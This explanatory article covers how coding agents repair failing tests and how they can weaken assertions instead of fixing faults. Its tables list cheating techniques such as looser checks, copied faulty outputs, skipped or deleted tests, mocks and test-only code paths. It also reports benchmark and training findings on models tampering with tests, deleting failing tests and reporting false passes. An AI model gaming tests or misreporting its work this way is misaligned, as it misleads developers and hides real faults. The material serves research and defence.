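# Protecting test assertions from coding agents during automated test repair

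## What does a test assertion check, and when does a failing test need repair?

An automated software test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and checks the result. Developers keep large collections of tests beside their code and rerun them after each change to find out quickly whether it broke something that used to work. When a test fails, someone has to work out why and then edit either the program or the test. This work may now fall to a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task finished. Test repair means changing a failing test, rather than the program, so that it runs and passes again. Some of this work is legitimate and tedious, and teams would like to hand it over. But an agent with permission to edit a test can always make it pass, whether or not the program works, by changing the result the test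 checks for. The difficulty is letting agents repair tests without letting them remove the check.

Tests differ in how much of the program they run. A unit test calls a single function or class and usually finishes in milliseconds. An end-to-end test operates the whole application as a user would, often through a real browser, so its outcome also depends on the page layout, the server, the database and the network. Many teams run both through continuous integration, a service that builds the program and runs its tests automatically whenever a developer submits a change.

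### Reaching a result and judging it

Suppose an online shop offers a 10% discount. An end-to-end test places an order worth 100 units of currency and checks that the customer pays 90. In Playwright, a tool for testing web pages in a browser, the test might look like this:

```ts
test('10% discount at checkout', async ({ page, cart }) => {        // SETUP: cart worth 100, coupon applied
  await page.goto('/checkout');                                     // REACH
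  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Place order' }).click();  // REACH
  const total = await page.getByTestId('total').innerText();        // REACH
  expect(Number(total)).toBe(90);                                   // JUDGE
});
```

In the first line, `page` and `cart` are fixtures, which set up the environment for each test, according to Playwright's *Fixtures*. Here `page` opens a clean browser page and `cart` fills a cart. *Anatomy of a test*, in the manual for the Python testing tool pytest, divides a test into four steps: arrange, act, assert and cleanup. The fixtures handle the arrange step, and the click is the act step.

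To click the button, the test finds it with an expression called a locator. Playwright's *Locators* recommends building locators from what a user perceives, such as the role "button" and the name "Place order". Such a locator stops matching when a designer relabels the button. Locators based on an element's position in the page's structure are even more fragile, since an extra box around the button can break them. The second locator in the example, `getByTestId('total')`, uses an identifier that developers add to the page for testing. Playwright describes test identifiers as the most resilient choice, with the drawback that they don't reflect the text and role a user would see.

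The last line is the assertion, which compares what the program did with what it should have done and fails the test if they differ. `toBe(90)` accepts only the number 90. Playwright's *Assertions* also lists looser comparisons, such as `toBeTruthy()`, which accepts any value that is not false, 0, null or similar, so totals of 100 and 9 would both pass. Replacing `toBe(90)` with `toBeTruthy()` is a small edit and an example of assertion weakening, which means changing a check so that it accepts results the original would have rejected.

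Only that line checks the size of the discount. Without it, the test would still open the page, click and read the total, and it would fail only if one of those steps failed. It would also execute just as much of the shop's code, so removing the line would not lower *coverage*, the usual measure of how much code a set of tests executes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise notes that coverage can show that a test reached a changed line, but the assertions determine whether the test would detect an incorrect output.

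### Four causes of a failure

The checkout test can fail for four quite different reasons, and only one of them calls for a new expected value.

| Cause | In the checkout test | What the run reports | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the program | A code change drops the coupon | Expected 90, received 100 | Fix the program, leave the test alone |
| Moved or renamed element | The button now reads "Confirm order" | Timeout, no "Place order" button | Update the locator, keep the 90 |
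| Obsolete or mistaken expectation | The shop has ended the discount | Expected 90, received 100 | Change 90 to 100, once whoever sets the prices confirms it |
| Unstable environment | The discount service is slow and the page still shows the full price | Expected 90, received 100, then perhaps a pass on the next run | Steady the environment or wait longer, keep the 90 |

In practice, a failure may not fit neatly into one row. If a test can't find a button, a designer may have renamed it, or a programmer may have deleted it by accident, leaving customers unable to order. In the second case, the "element" problem is really a fault in the program. An expectation can also be wrong from the start, for instance because the test's author overlooked a rule that excludes some goods from the coupon. Strictly speaking, a test is obsolete only when the intended behaviour has changed since the test was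 written.

The best count of test-side faults is fairly old. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code* (Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah, 2015) classified 443 reports of bugs in the tests of Apache open-source projects. In 97% of them, the test failed although the program was correct. Of these false alarms, 25% came from semantic mistakes in the test, including faulty assertions, 21% from flaky tests, 18% from differences in the environment and 14% from obsolete tests. Updating the expected value would therefore have been the wrong fix for most of them. The sample excludes failures where developers had to fix the program, so it cannot show how common the cause in the table's first row is.

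*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) classifies 4,787 failures from ten models working as coding agents through long chains of change requests. In about 28% of the failures, the agent broke behaviour that the request did not ask it to change. In about 33%, the test was suspect because it seemed stricter than the specification, broken or ambiguous. Language models assigned these labels, and the tests came from a benchmark rather than a company's own suite, so the percentages are only indicative. Still, both shares are large enough that an agent would often be wrong if it always blamed the program or always blamed the test.

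Instability makes the other diagnoses less reliable. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) defines flaky tests as those whose outcomes alternate between pass and fail without any change to the code. A repairer often can't determine the cause from the available evidence. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) looked for the causes of 86 flaky end-to-end tests in the test code and the continuous-integration log, identifying a cause for 36 and recording the other 50 as unknown. In three cases the cause was a runtime condition that the test code does not show. One of these was a slow price feed, similar to the case in the last row of the table.

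Some testing tools separate out part of this noise. If a fixture breaks, for example because its database is down, pytest marks the test as having an error. Pytest's *About fixtures* explains that this means the test "couldn't even be attempted". Timing problems also have a fix that doesn't change the expected value. The `toBe` comparison in the example checks the total once, while Playwright's `toHaveText('90')` keeps checking the page for up to five seconds by default. Replacing `toBe` with `toHaveText` edits the assertion line, but it is a good edit because it changes how long the check waits and the expected total is still 90.

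### The oracle problem

Three of the four rows can produce the same message, "expected 90, received 100." The message shows that the program and the expectation disagree, but deciding which is wrong requires other information, such as the shop's current pricing rule.

Testing researchers call whatever decides that an observed behaviour is correct a *test oracle*, a term that dates from 1978. In most automated tests the assertions play this part. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give it a compact form. They treat an oracle *D* as a function that takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a system and what came back, and returns true (acceptable) or false. *D* need not have an answer for every record. Beside it they place an imaginary oracle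 *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. Two properties follow:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, so that everything it accepts really is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, so that it accepts everything that is correct.

In the run where the page shows 100, the assertion returns *D(a)* = false. If the discount is still on offer, *G(a)* is also false and the assertion has caught a fault. If the shop has ended the discount, *G(a)* is true and the assertion is now incomplete because it rejects correct behaviour. In both cases the log contains *D(a)* but not *G(a)*, which Barr and colleagues say "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". They regard a human as the final source of the answer when no specification or other automated source provides it.

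The false alarms that Vahabzadeh and colleagues counted are failures of completeness. Failures of soundness, where the test passes but the program is wrong, made up only 15 of their 443 reports. Such failures are surely underreported, since a passing test gives nobody a reason to file a report. In six of the 15 cases, the test lacked an assertion it needed, and in four, an assertion checked the wrong condition or variable. In two of the 15, correcting the test made it fail and exposed a fault in the program.

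Where the 90 came from also matters. Somebody may have derived it from a written pricing rule, or run the shop's code once and copied the number it printed. The assertion would be identical either way. If the 90 came from the rule, the assertion can expose a discount bug that was there from the start, but if it was copied from the output, the assertion can only catch later changes. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles, and sorted them by the source of the verdict's authority, meaning what one would cite to defend a pass or a fail. Just over half of the studies reached their verdicts without a specification.

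A repairer therefore cannot settle the dispute by reading the assertion more carefully. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that any method state which source of authority resolves a disagreement. Even then, people can differ. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) reduces the oracle to the question "should test t have passed or failed on revision R?" and acknowledges that engineers may answer it differently. It suggests letting the proposed change's author decide, whether person or machine. That is sensible when the author is a person who answers to colleagues, but an agent would be deciding the result of a test that is supposed to check its own work.

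Language models may also be inclined to change the test. *REACCEPT* (2024), which describes a test-updating system, reports that its model tended to presume that any change to the program made the related tests obsolete. Newer models may not do this, but in the checkout case, a model that did would see "received 100" and change the assertion to "expect 100".

### What a passing test shows after a repair

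Automated repair normally runs as a repair loop, in which an agent edits a test, runs it, reads the result and edits again. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a working example for browser tests. One component runs the test script and saves the pass or fail status, the error logs and a snapshot of the page. Another analyses the failure, writes a revised script and sends it back for the next run. Lee identifies the feedback as the weak point, since it consists only of the next run's outcome. In the notation above, the loop searches for an edited check *D′* that returns true, without access to *G*. The feedback is also noisy, as navigation or environment timeouts appeared in 120 of Lee's 300 execution reports.

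Suppose the shop's code really has stopped applying the 10% coupon. An agent could make the test pass by restoring the discount, changing 90 to 100, replacing `toBe(90)` with `toBeTruthy()`, or deleting the assertion. Only restoring the discount corrects the price customers pay.

Well before language models, *ReAssert* (Daniel, Jagannath and colleagues) presented a repair tool for Java unit tests and pointed out that anyone could trivially "repair" a failing test by removing all its code. One of the tool's own methods reran the test, recorded the value the program returned and proposed it as the new expected value, which a developer then had to approve. In the paper's example, a shopping cart test expected a total of 3 dollars for two red pens because a coupon gave two for the price of one. A new rule then limited the coupon to black pens, so the total became 6 and the test failed. ReAssert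 replaced the 3 with a 6, which was the right repair because the rule had changed. It would have proposed the same edit if a programmer had broken the coupon by accident.

Case studies of ReAssert suggest how often repairing a failing test can hide a real fault. In two related research projects, ReAssert found a passing repair for all 20 failing tests. The developers accepted 14, and the other six failures turned out to be regressions, meaning new faults in behaviour that used to work. In a third project they accepted 15 of 17, and the remaining two were again regressions. In total, 8 of the 37 suggested repairs would have made a test pass despite a real fault. These are small numbers from research software whose expected outputs changed often, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere. But in any project, a passing result doesn't show whether a repair is correct or hides a fault.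 Here, it took the developers' review to tell the 8 from the other 29.

Copying the program's output into the assertion is still a standard technique. In *YATE*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues (2025) generate unit tests with a language model and, when an assertion fails, replace the expected number or string with whatever the program returned. Together with repairs to code that did not compile and other improvements, this raised the share of generated tests that passed from about 51% to 90% when the model wrote tests for a whole class at a time. This is reasonable for new tests meant to record present behaviour and catch later changes, though Konstantinou and colleagues note that making a failing assertion pass is easy, while determining whether a passing one should fail is hard. Applying the same rule to an existing test that has just caught a fault would make the test expect the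 faulty result. The checkout test would then expect 100 and fail as soon as somebody restored the discount.

A false pass also misdirects later work. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system and compiler written entirely by AI, calls a false pass the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it. In that project, a test of memory pointers kept passing while the compiler's multiplication was broken, because the test wrote and read its arrays with the same wrong formula and the two errors cancelled out. The weak test was discovered only during the search for the multiplication fault, and it remained as weak as before.

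## Why would an agent weaken a test instead of fixing the fault?

The edits that make the checkout test pass without fixing the coupon vary in how much damage they do, and some are much harder to notice than others.

### What counts as weakening

Every assertion has a set of accepted results, the values for which the test passes. For `toBe(90)`, the set contains only 90. An edit weakens the assertion if the new set contains a result that the old one excluded.

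| Edit | Relation between the sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewriting | *A′* equals *A* | `toBe(90)` becomes `toEqual(90)` |
| Strengthening | *A′* is only part of *A* | `toBeGreaterThan(0)` becomes `toBe(90)` |
| Pure weakening | *A′* contains all of *A* and more | `toBe(90)` becomes `toBeTruthy()` |
| Contradiction | *A′* and *A* have nothing in common | `toBe(90)` becomes `toBe(100)` |

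A contradiction is also a weakening by this definition, because the test now accepts 100. Unlike a looser check, the changed test also rejects the correct total of 90.

The definition follows from *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011), which describes an oracle as the set of test and program pairs that it passes. The paper revises an older model that gave each testing system exactly one oracle, so it couldn't be used to compare two. The older model also required only that an oracle pass every correct program, and Staats and colleagues point out that an oracle that always returns true meets this requirement. Such an oracle is complete, in the sense defined earlier, but catches nothing. Pure weakening moves an assertion in that direction. It can never make the assertion reject more correct results, but every wrong result it newly accepts makes the assertion less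 sound.

Sometimes weakening a test is the right thing to do. Staats and colleagues give the example of an oracle that expects 1⅓ when the program returns 1.3334, which is accurate enough for its purpose. Allowing a small margin of error weakens the assertion but improves the test. The definition of weakening describes what an edit does to the check, so somebody still has to decide whether the edit was justified.

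### Five faults at the checkout

Suppose the correct total is still 90 and five faulty versions of the shop each return a different total. The table shows which versions of the test would fail, and so catch each fault.

| Total | Possible fault | `toBe(90)` | `toBe(100)` | `toBeTruthy()` | No assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | The code ignores the coupon | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
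| 110 | The code adds the discount | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 10 | The page shows the discount, not the total | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 0 | The total never changes from its starting value | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| null | The calculation returns nothing | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| **Faults caught** | | **5** | **4** | **2** | **0** |

`toBeTruthy()` does badly because it was never meant for prices and can detect little more than a zero or missing total. It would be weaker still if the agent also removed the conversion to a number. Empty text fails the check, according to Grafana Labs, but the text "0" isn't empty and would pass. *Disallow using toBeTruthy() & toBeFalsy() (no-truthy-falsy)* documents an automatic code-style rule, off by default, against such checks on the grounds that they encourage "weaker tests".

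The `toBe(100)` column is more worrying because that assertion catches four of the five faults but misses the one the shop has now. Mutation testing is based on counting caught faults, and by that count an assertion that copies a wrong answer can score higher than a vague one.

### Forms of weakening and the traces they leave

An agent can enlarge the set of accepted results without touching the expected value. *TDFlow* (2025), which describes a system of agents that write code to satisfy tests, includes a checklist that three reviewers used to look for such tricks. It covers skipped tests, weaker or missing assertions, altered test environments and settings that run fewer tests. Alibaba's Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), uses the name test-oracle tampering for changes to whatever judges correctness, and its definition also includes stored outputs. The main forms look like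 this on the checkout test:

| Form | Example | Trace in an ordinary test report |
|---|---|---|
| Looser comparison | `toBe(90)` becomes `toBeGreaterThan(0)` | None |
| Value copied from faulty output | `toBe(90)` becomes `toBe(100)` | None |
| Deleted assertion | The `expect` line disappears | None |
| Deleted test | The whole test disappears | One test fewer in the total |
| Skipped test | `test(...)` becomes `test.skip(...)` | A separate count of skipped tests |
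| Narrowed scope | The settings gain `testIgnore: '**/checkout*'` | Fewer tests in the total |
| Swallowed exception | `try { expect(total).toBe(90) } catch {}` | None |
| Mocked-out behaviour | A stand-in pricing service always returns 90 | None |
| Regenerated snapshot | Someone reruns the tests with `--update-snapshots` | Perhaps a notice in that run, then none |

A failing assertion raises an exception, an error signal that normally stops the test. The `try` and `catch` in the table discard that signal. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, useful when the real one is slow or unavailable. Here, it replaces the calculation that the test should check. A snapshot is a stored copy of earlier output, such as a picture of the page, and regenerating it has the same effect as copying the faulty value.

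Only tests that no longer run leave visible traces, and even these are easy to overlook. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests* explains that the tool counts skipped tests separately but hides the details unless the user asks for them. pytest also has a marker called xfail, for "expected to fail", which lets a test run without its failure making the whole suite fail. A deleted test leaves even less behind. In the browser-testing system that Lee studied, the agent removed a navigation test it could not repair, and the final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests, so only somebody who knew the earlier total could have spotted the loss.

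For the other forms, a reader has to look at the edit itself. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) does this with a language model that compares each repaired test with the version developers committed.

A test that expects an error also has an accepted set. If a test requires the shop to raise a "coupon expired" error and an agent changes it to accept any error, the test will also pass when the database crashes. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) checks for this weakness by making the program raise a different type of error and seeing whether the test fails. Copying can also go wrong with errors. When a generated test fails because the program throws an exception, the YATE tool of Konstantinou and colleagues replaces the last assertion with one that expects that exception. If an agent followed this rule when the shop's checkout crashed, the new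 test would require the crash.

A test can also get its expected value from the code under test when it runs, which the blog post *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* calls "assertion laundering". If a shop calculates its totals with `discountedPrice`, the assertion `expect(total).toBe(discountedPrice(cart))` still passes when that function is wrong, because both sides contain the same error. The assertion has no fixed expected number, so the results it accepts change with the program.

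An agent can also get a false pass without changing the test. The checklist in *TDFlow* also includes program code that runs only during testing, such as `if (testing) return 90`. With this code, the test gets the 90 its assertion requires, while customers still pay 100. Protecting assertions doesn't prevent this kind of cheating.

### Missing intent, easy edits and instructions to pass

The simplest explanation is that the agent doesn't know what the test was for. Lee found a deleted test and an assertion changed from "equals 5" to "is truthy", and attributes both to the system having no model of what a test *should* validate. Both edits produced a pass, which was all the repair loop measured.

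Whether a test repair is safe depends more on having a known correct answer than on the type of edit. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models wrote test suites for programming problems and often chose a usable input but worked out the wrong expected output. The repair procedure ran a solution already known to be correct and copied its output into the test. In the main experiment it never deleted assertions, because deleting them would have produced more "valid" suites simply by making them check less. In the checkout example, the only program the agent can run is the one under suspicion.

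Editing the check is also usually less work. Changing 90 to 100 takes one edit to a line that the failure message points to. Restoring the coupon may mean tracing the price through several files, understanding why another developer changed one of them, and rerunning other tests to check that the fix broke nothing else. The difference in effort matters most when the agent is stuck. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini model occasionally cheated on number puzzles when it could not find a solution, for example by making the checking function always return true.

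Instructions can also lead an agent to weaken a test. "Make the tests pass" literally permits every edit in the table above. Playwright's healer, an agent that repairs browser tests, has instructions to do the most reasonable thing possible to pass the test. A person given such a request would probably understand that the discount is supposed to work, but the agent has to infer this because the wording doesn't state it.

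These reasons don't mean that agents usually weaken tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged contributions to 391 Java projects and found that those made with an agent's help modified and deleted existing tests less often than human contributions of the same size. But the sample contains only changes the projects accepted, and the count doesn't show whether a modified test became weaker.

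### How training can reward a weakened test

During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the score often comes from running tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests as a *proxy*, or measurable substitute, for what people want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing the intended task.

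Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, give the arithmetic for a small coding agent from Microsoft Research. The agent makes eight attempts at each task. An attempt earns a basic reward *R* of 1 if the grading tests pass and 0 if they fail. The trainers then compare it with the other seven:

*advantage* = (*R* − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Imagine that one attempt at the checkout task restores the coupon, another changes the test to expect 100, and six fail. If the edited test counted as a pass, the average reward would be 0.25. The formula would give the repair and the test edit the same advantage, about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6, so training would make the steps in both passing attempts more likely.

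Kim and colleagues also reduce the reward for successful attempts that exceed a certain length, to keep the agent's reasoning short. In the imagined case, this could give the one-line edit a higher reward than a long search for the fault.

FrogNano's agent couldn't earn reward by weakening tests, because the grading system overwrote any tests it had changed. Confirmed cheating attempts, mostly efforts to weaken a graded test, stayed at or below 3% of runs as the agent's score on a standard set of coding tasks rose from 49.1% to 61.5%. None succeeded. The low rate is consistent with training not reinforcing attempts that earn no reward, though the attempts didn't disappear.

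*Countdown-Code* studies a setting where the edited test does count. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and another file, `test.py`, contains the check. The model can edit both. Training rewards a pass, while the experimenters separately calculate whether the answer is correct. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the check, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

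Khalifa and colleagues then trained models on about 15,600 example solutions from o4-mini before reinforcement learning, keeping every example that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models that had previously resisted cheating now learned it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and in the worst cases over 96% of their final answers were cheats. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed close to zero. The filter had kept the cheating examples because they passed the test, and reinforcement learning later rewarded cheating for the same reason.

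The models also weakened the test in different ways. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had seen the examples replaced the check with one that always returned true. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, usually changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach, which is similar to changing 90 to 100. The experiment used small models in a deliberately simple setting, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often a current coding agent would cheat.

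*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle and again found that a model trained on the test result alone quickly learned to exploit the test. Adding a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations kept cheating low, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in more realistic coding environments, where some tasks rewarded hacks. They measured its cheating rate, the share of deliberately impossible tasks that it made pass. The rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of programming problems, but only slightly on tasks from larger software projects. Teaching the model beforehand never to game an evaluation did not prevent the change, and neither did continuing to reward it for following that rule. An instruction not to cheat may therefore do little to stop a model from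 cheating if its training has rewarded it for doing so.

Developers have responded by preventing agents' test edits from affecting the score. *Maco-RL* (2026), for example, isolates and restores the test files. In the Qwen Team's already hardened training environment, runs with test-oracle tampering passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Tampering evidently didn't help agents pass there, though agents may also tamper more on tasks they are already failing. *The Verification Horizon* found a stronger link between success and looking up a published fix, which protecting test files doesn't prevent.

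These measures remove the reward during training, but they don't stop the agent from editing tests when a company later uses it on its own code. There, the code may well be checked against the altered assertion.

### Cheating or an honest mistake?

An agent might also change 90 to 100 because it wrongly concluded that the shop ended the discount, and this edit would be identical to one made to game the test. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* calls a failing test a true positive if it should have failed and a false positive if it should have passed. An honest agent can mistake a true positive for a false positive, while an agent gaming the test makes it pass in either case.

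Sometimes the test itself is wrong. The Qwen Team found a task that asked for code to delete a dataset, and its test expected a message with a typo. A correct program that spelled the message properly would have failed.

But "the test is wrong" is a poor default assumption. *Easy over Hard* (2024) examined 7,159 failed test logs from an industrial partner. Bugs in the program caused 63.7% of the failures, and bugs and environment problems together caused over 86%. Faulty test scripts and third-party libraries combined caused less than 14%. The proportions will vary between companies.

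The agent's explanation doesn't settle the matter, because the agent could plausibly cite an outdated discount for either kind of edit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale. Thaman interprets this to mean that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

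A more useful check is to give the agent the current pricing rule and run the repair again. If it now keeps the 90 and fixes the coupon, the earlier edit was probably a mistake that better information can prevent. If it changes the 90 anyway, more documentation is unlikely to help, and the agent shouldn't have permission to make that change alone.

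## How often do agents tamper with tests?

Test tampering is hard to count because an honest edit and a dishonest one can look the same. One way to measure it is to give agents tasks that they can't pass honestly, so any pass must involve cheating. Another is to give them solvable tasks, leave the tests editable and inspect what they did. Several models cheated on about half or more of the impossible tasks, but three commercial coding agents almost never edited a test file on solvable problems.

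### Tasks with no honest pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made tasks from two existing collections impossible. SWE-bench contains real issues from open-source Python projects, and resolving one may mean changing several files. LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems, which usually need a single function. Each task has a written description of the intended behaviour and a set of tests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, altered the tests in one of two ways:

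- A *one-off* alteration changes one expected value. In a LiveCodeBench task about counting certain integers in a range, the right answer for one input is 2, and the altered test demands 3.
- A *conflicting* alteration repeats an existing check with a different expected value, so the same input must produce two different results.

In the checkout example, the pricing rule would still take 10% off, but a one-off test would expect 91 instead of 90, and a conflicting test would expect both 90 and 91. An agent that follows the rule fails either test. To pass, it has to edit the test or make the program break the rule, so the ideal cheating rate is zero.

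Because a language model's alterations may not work as intended, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered SWE-bench test against the project's known fix and against the unrepaired program, and threw out any test that passed with either. That removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They also dropped tasks whose known fix didn't work in their environment, which left 349 tasks in each version. They didn't check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because that collection has no standard solutions.

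The check confirms that the known fix fails the altered test, but not that the description rules out what the test requires. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents a system for finding such contradictions before an agent starts, and classifies 349 SWE-bench tasks altered in the same style. In 51 of them, the altered assertion tests behaviour that the description doesn't specify. For example, one description was about stacking matrices, but the alteration changed an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. Passing that test would still be wrong, because the correct entry is still 6. In less obvious cases, though, an agent could pass the altered test without contradicting its instructions, so a few passes may be honest mistakes.

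In one case reported by Zhong and colleagues, the task was to stop using an outdated database option, but the altered test still required that option to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and cited backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

The agents could read and edit the tests, as they could in most real projects. They could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues instructed them in capital letters not to modify the tests, and to stop if a test contradicted the described behaviour. The researchers chose this strict wording after finding that looser prompts led to more cheating, so careless instructions don't explain the main results.

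### Rates for models from 2025

For OpenAI's GPT-5, the rate depended heavily on the type of task:

| GPT-5's cheating rate | One expected value changed | Contradictory check added |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (349 tasks) | 76% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench (103 tasks) | 2.9% | 1% |

Like GPT-5, other models often cheated on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of these tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49%, and the average across the tested models was 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, though Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than its older Sonnet 3.7.

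The low LiveCodeBench rates should be read with caution. The 2.9% amounts to three tasks, and the models had tools for opening and editing files on SWE-bench, while in the main LiveCodeBench runs they only sent back code and had no tool for changing a test file. But the missing tools can't be the whole explanation. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which presents a benchmark built on the same contest problems, notes that GPT-5's rate in *ImpossibleBench* stayed at around 0% even with a full set of tools. Contest problems don't prevent cheating in general either, because o3 cheated on 33% of those with contradictory checks.

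On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original task was easier. They suggest that an agent may need to understand the code before it can find a shortcut. The finding is still consistent with the idea that agents cheat when they are stuck, since no agent can complete an impossible task honestly. But it suggests that some agents leave a check alone only because they haven't worked out how to get past it.

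### How much of the cheating was test editing?

The cheating rate counts every pass, however the agent obtained it. Zhong and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4, sort the cheating runs by method. One method was to modify the tests. In the other three, the agent left the tests alone and changed the program so that it passed them without behaving as described.

On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, test editing accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used the four cheating methods more evenly, with each method making up more than 14% of their cheating.

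These shares give a rough estimate of how often each model edited tests. If Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks and edited tests in at least 79% of those cases, it edited tests on about 40% of all tasks. For GPT-5, test editing made up between 14% and 58% of the cheating, because the other three methods made up at least 14% each. With a cheating rate of 54%, that is between 8% and 31% of all tasks. The estimates are rough because the shares combine runs with two different sets of tools, while the 50% and 54% cheating rates come from only one.

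When only one expected value was wrong, OpenAI's models mostly changed the program to match the test. Most of GPT-5's 76% therefore did not involve editing tests, so locking the assertions would not have prevented it. The Claude models still mostly edited the tests.

Not all of these edits were necessarily bad. Zhong and colleagues give an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The altered test copied an object and required one of its settings, a class, to be different in the copy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion to require that the two be the same, and added a comment explaining why Python works this way. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but the new assertion was right and the old one was wrong. Gabor and colleagues object that many of the cheats in *ImpossibleBench* are corrections of this kind, which are arguably desirable.

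The objection doesn't excuse the agents, which were told to stop and explain the problem, but it does limit what the 79% means. That figure measures how often models edited tests they were told to leave alone. It doesn't separate edits that restored a correct value from edits that loosened or removed a check, and only the second kind would count as harmful weakening.

Following a wrong test can also do more damage than editing it without permission. In an example from Biyani and Dvijotham, the task asked an agent to preserve a defence against session fixation, an attack in which an intruder takes over a visitor's login session. The altered test conflicted with the defence, so the agent removed the defence, against its instructions, and reported that all tests passed.

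The count also misses some attempts, because an agent that tries to cheat and still fails the tests gets the same score as an honest agent that fails. Gabor and colleagues found such failed attempts in their experiments.

### Newer models

Biyani and Dvijotham give a SWE-bench cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI. They don't report the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts behind this headline figure, and their experiments deal with detecting contradictory tasks instead. The figure suggests that cheating on impossible tasks persists, but it isn't enough to show that cheating has risen since GPT-5's 76%, because changing the prompt alone moved some of the rates in *ImpossibleBench* by much more than five points.

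Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April report on the model's abilities and safety, includes two versions of the company's own impossible-task test. One adds no special instructions and the other explicitly discourages hacking. Mythos Preview cheated less often than all earlier Claude models in both versions, although Anthropic calls the difference slight. The test compares only Anthropic's models on Anthropic's tasks, so the results can't be used to rank them against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gabor and colleagues made a related criticism of the company's earlier reward-hacking tests, because Anthropic had not released the tasks and had tested only Claude models on them.

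The same document contains more direct evidence about deleted tests. Anthropic used automated tools to review several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training. Among other problems, it found cases where the model deleted failing tests without fixing the underlying fault, as earlier models had done. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. The records also come from training runs, some of which predate the model's final form.

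Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, has no section on impossible tasks. Anthropic judged the model slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on its broad measures of safe behaviour, but those measures cover behaviours ranging from deception to misuse and don't show how often the model edits tests.

### Problems that agents can solve

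For *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and left most of them solvable. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, a file of test cases and the script that ran them. It could edit any of these files. Gabor and colleagues also held back up to ten more test cases for each problem, which the agents didn't know about.

To find cheating, they ran the hidden cases, checked whether the test files had changed and asked language models to judge the solutions. A person then reviewed the suspicious ones. They tested three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems with clear and correct tests, the runs ended as follows:

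| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Honest but incorrect | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Partial shortcut that works for some inputs | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Stored answers to test cases | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited test file | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted test file | 0 | 0 | 5 |

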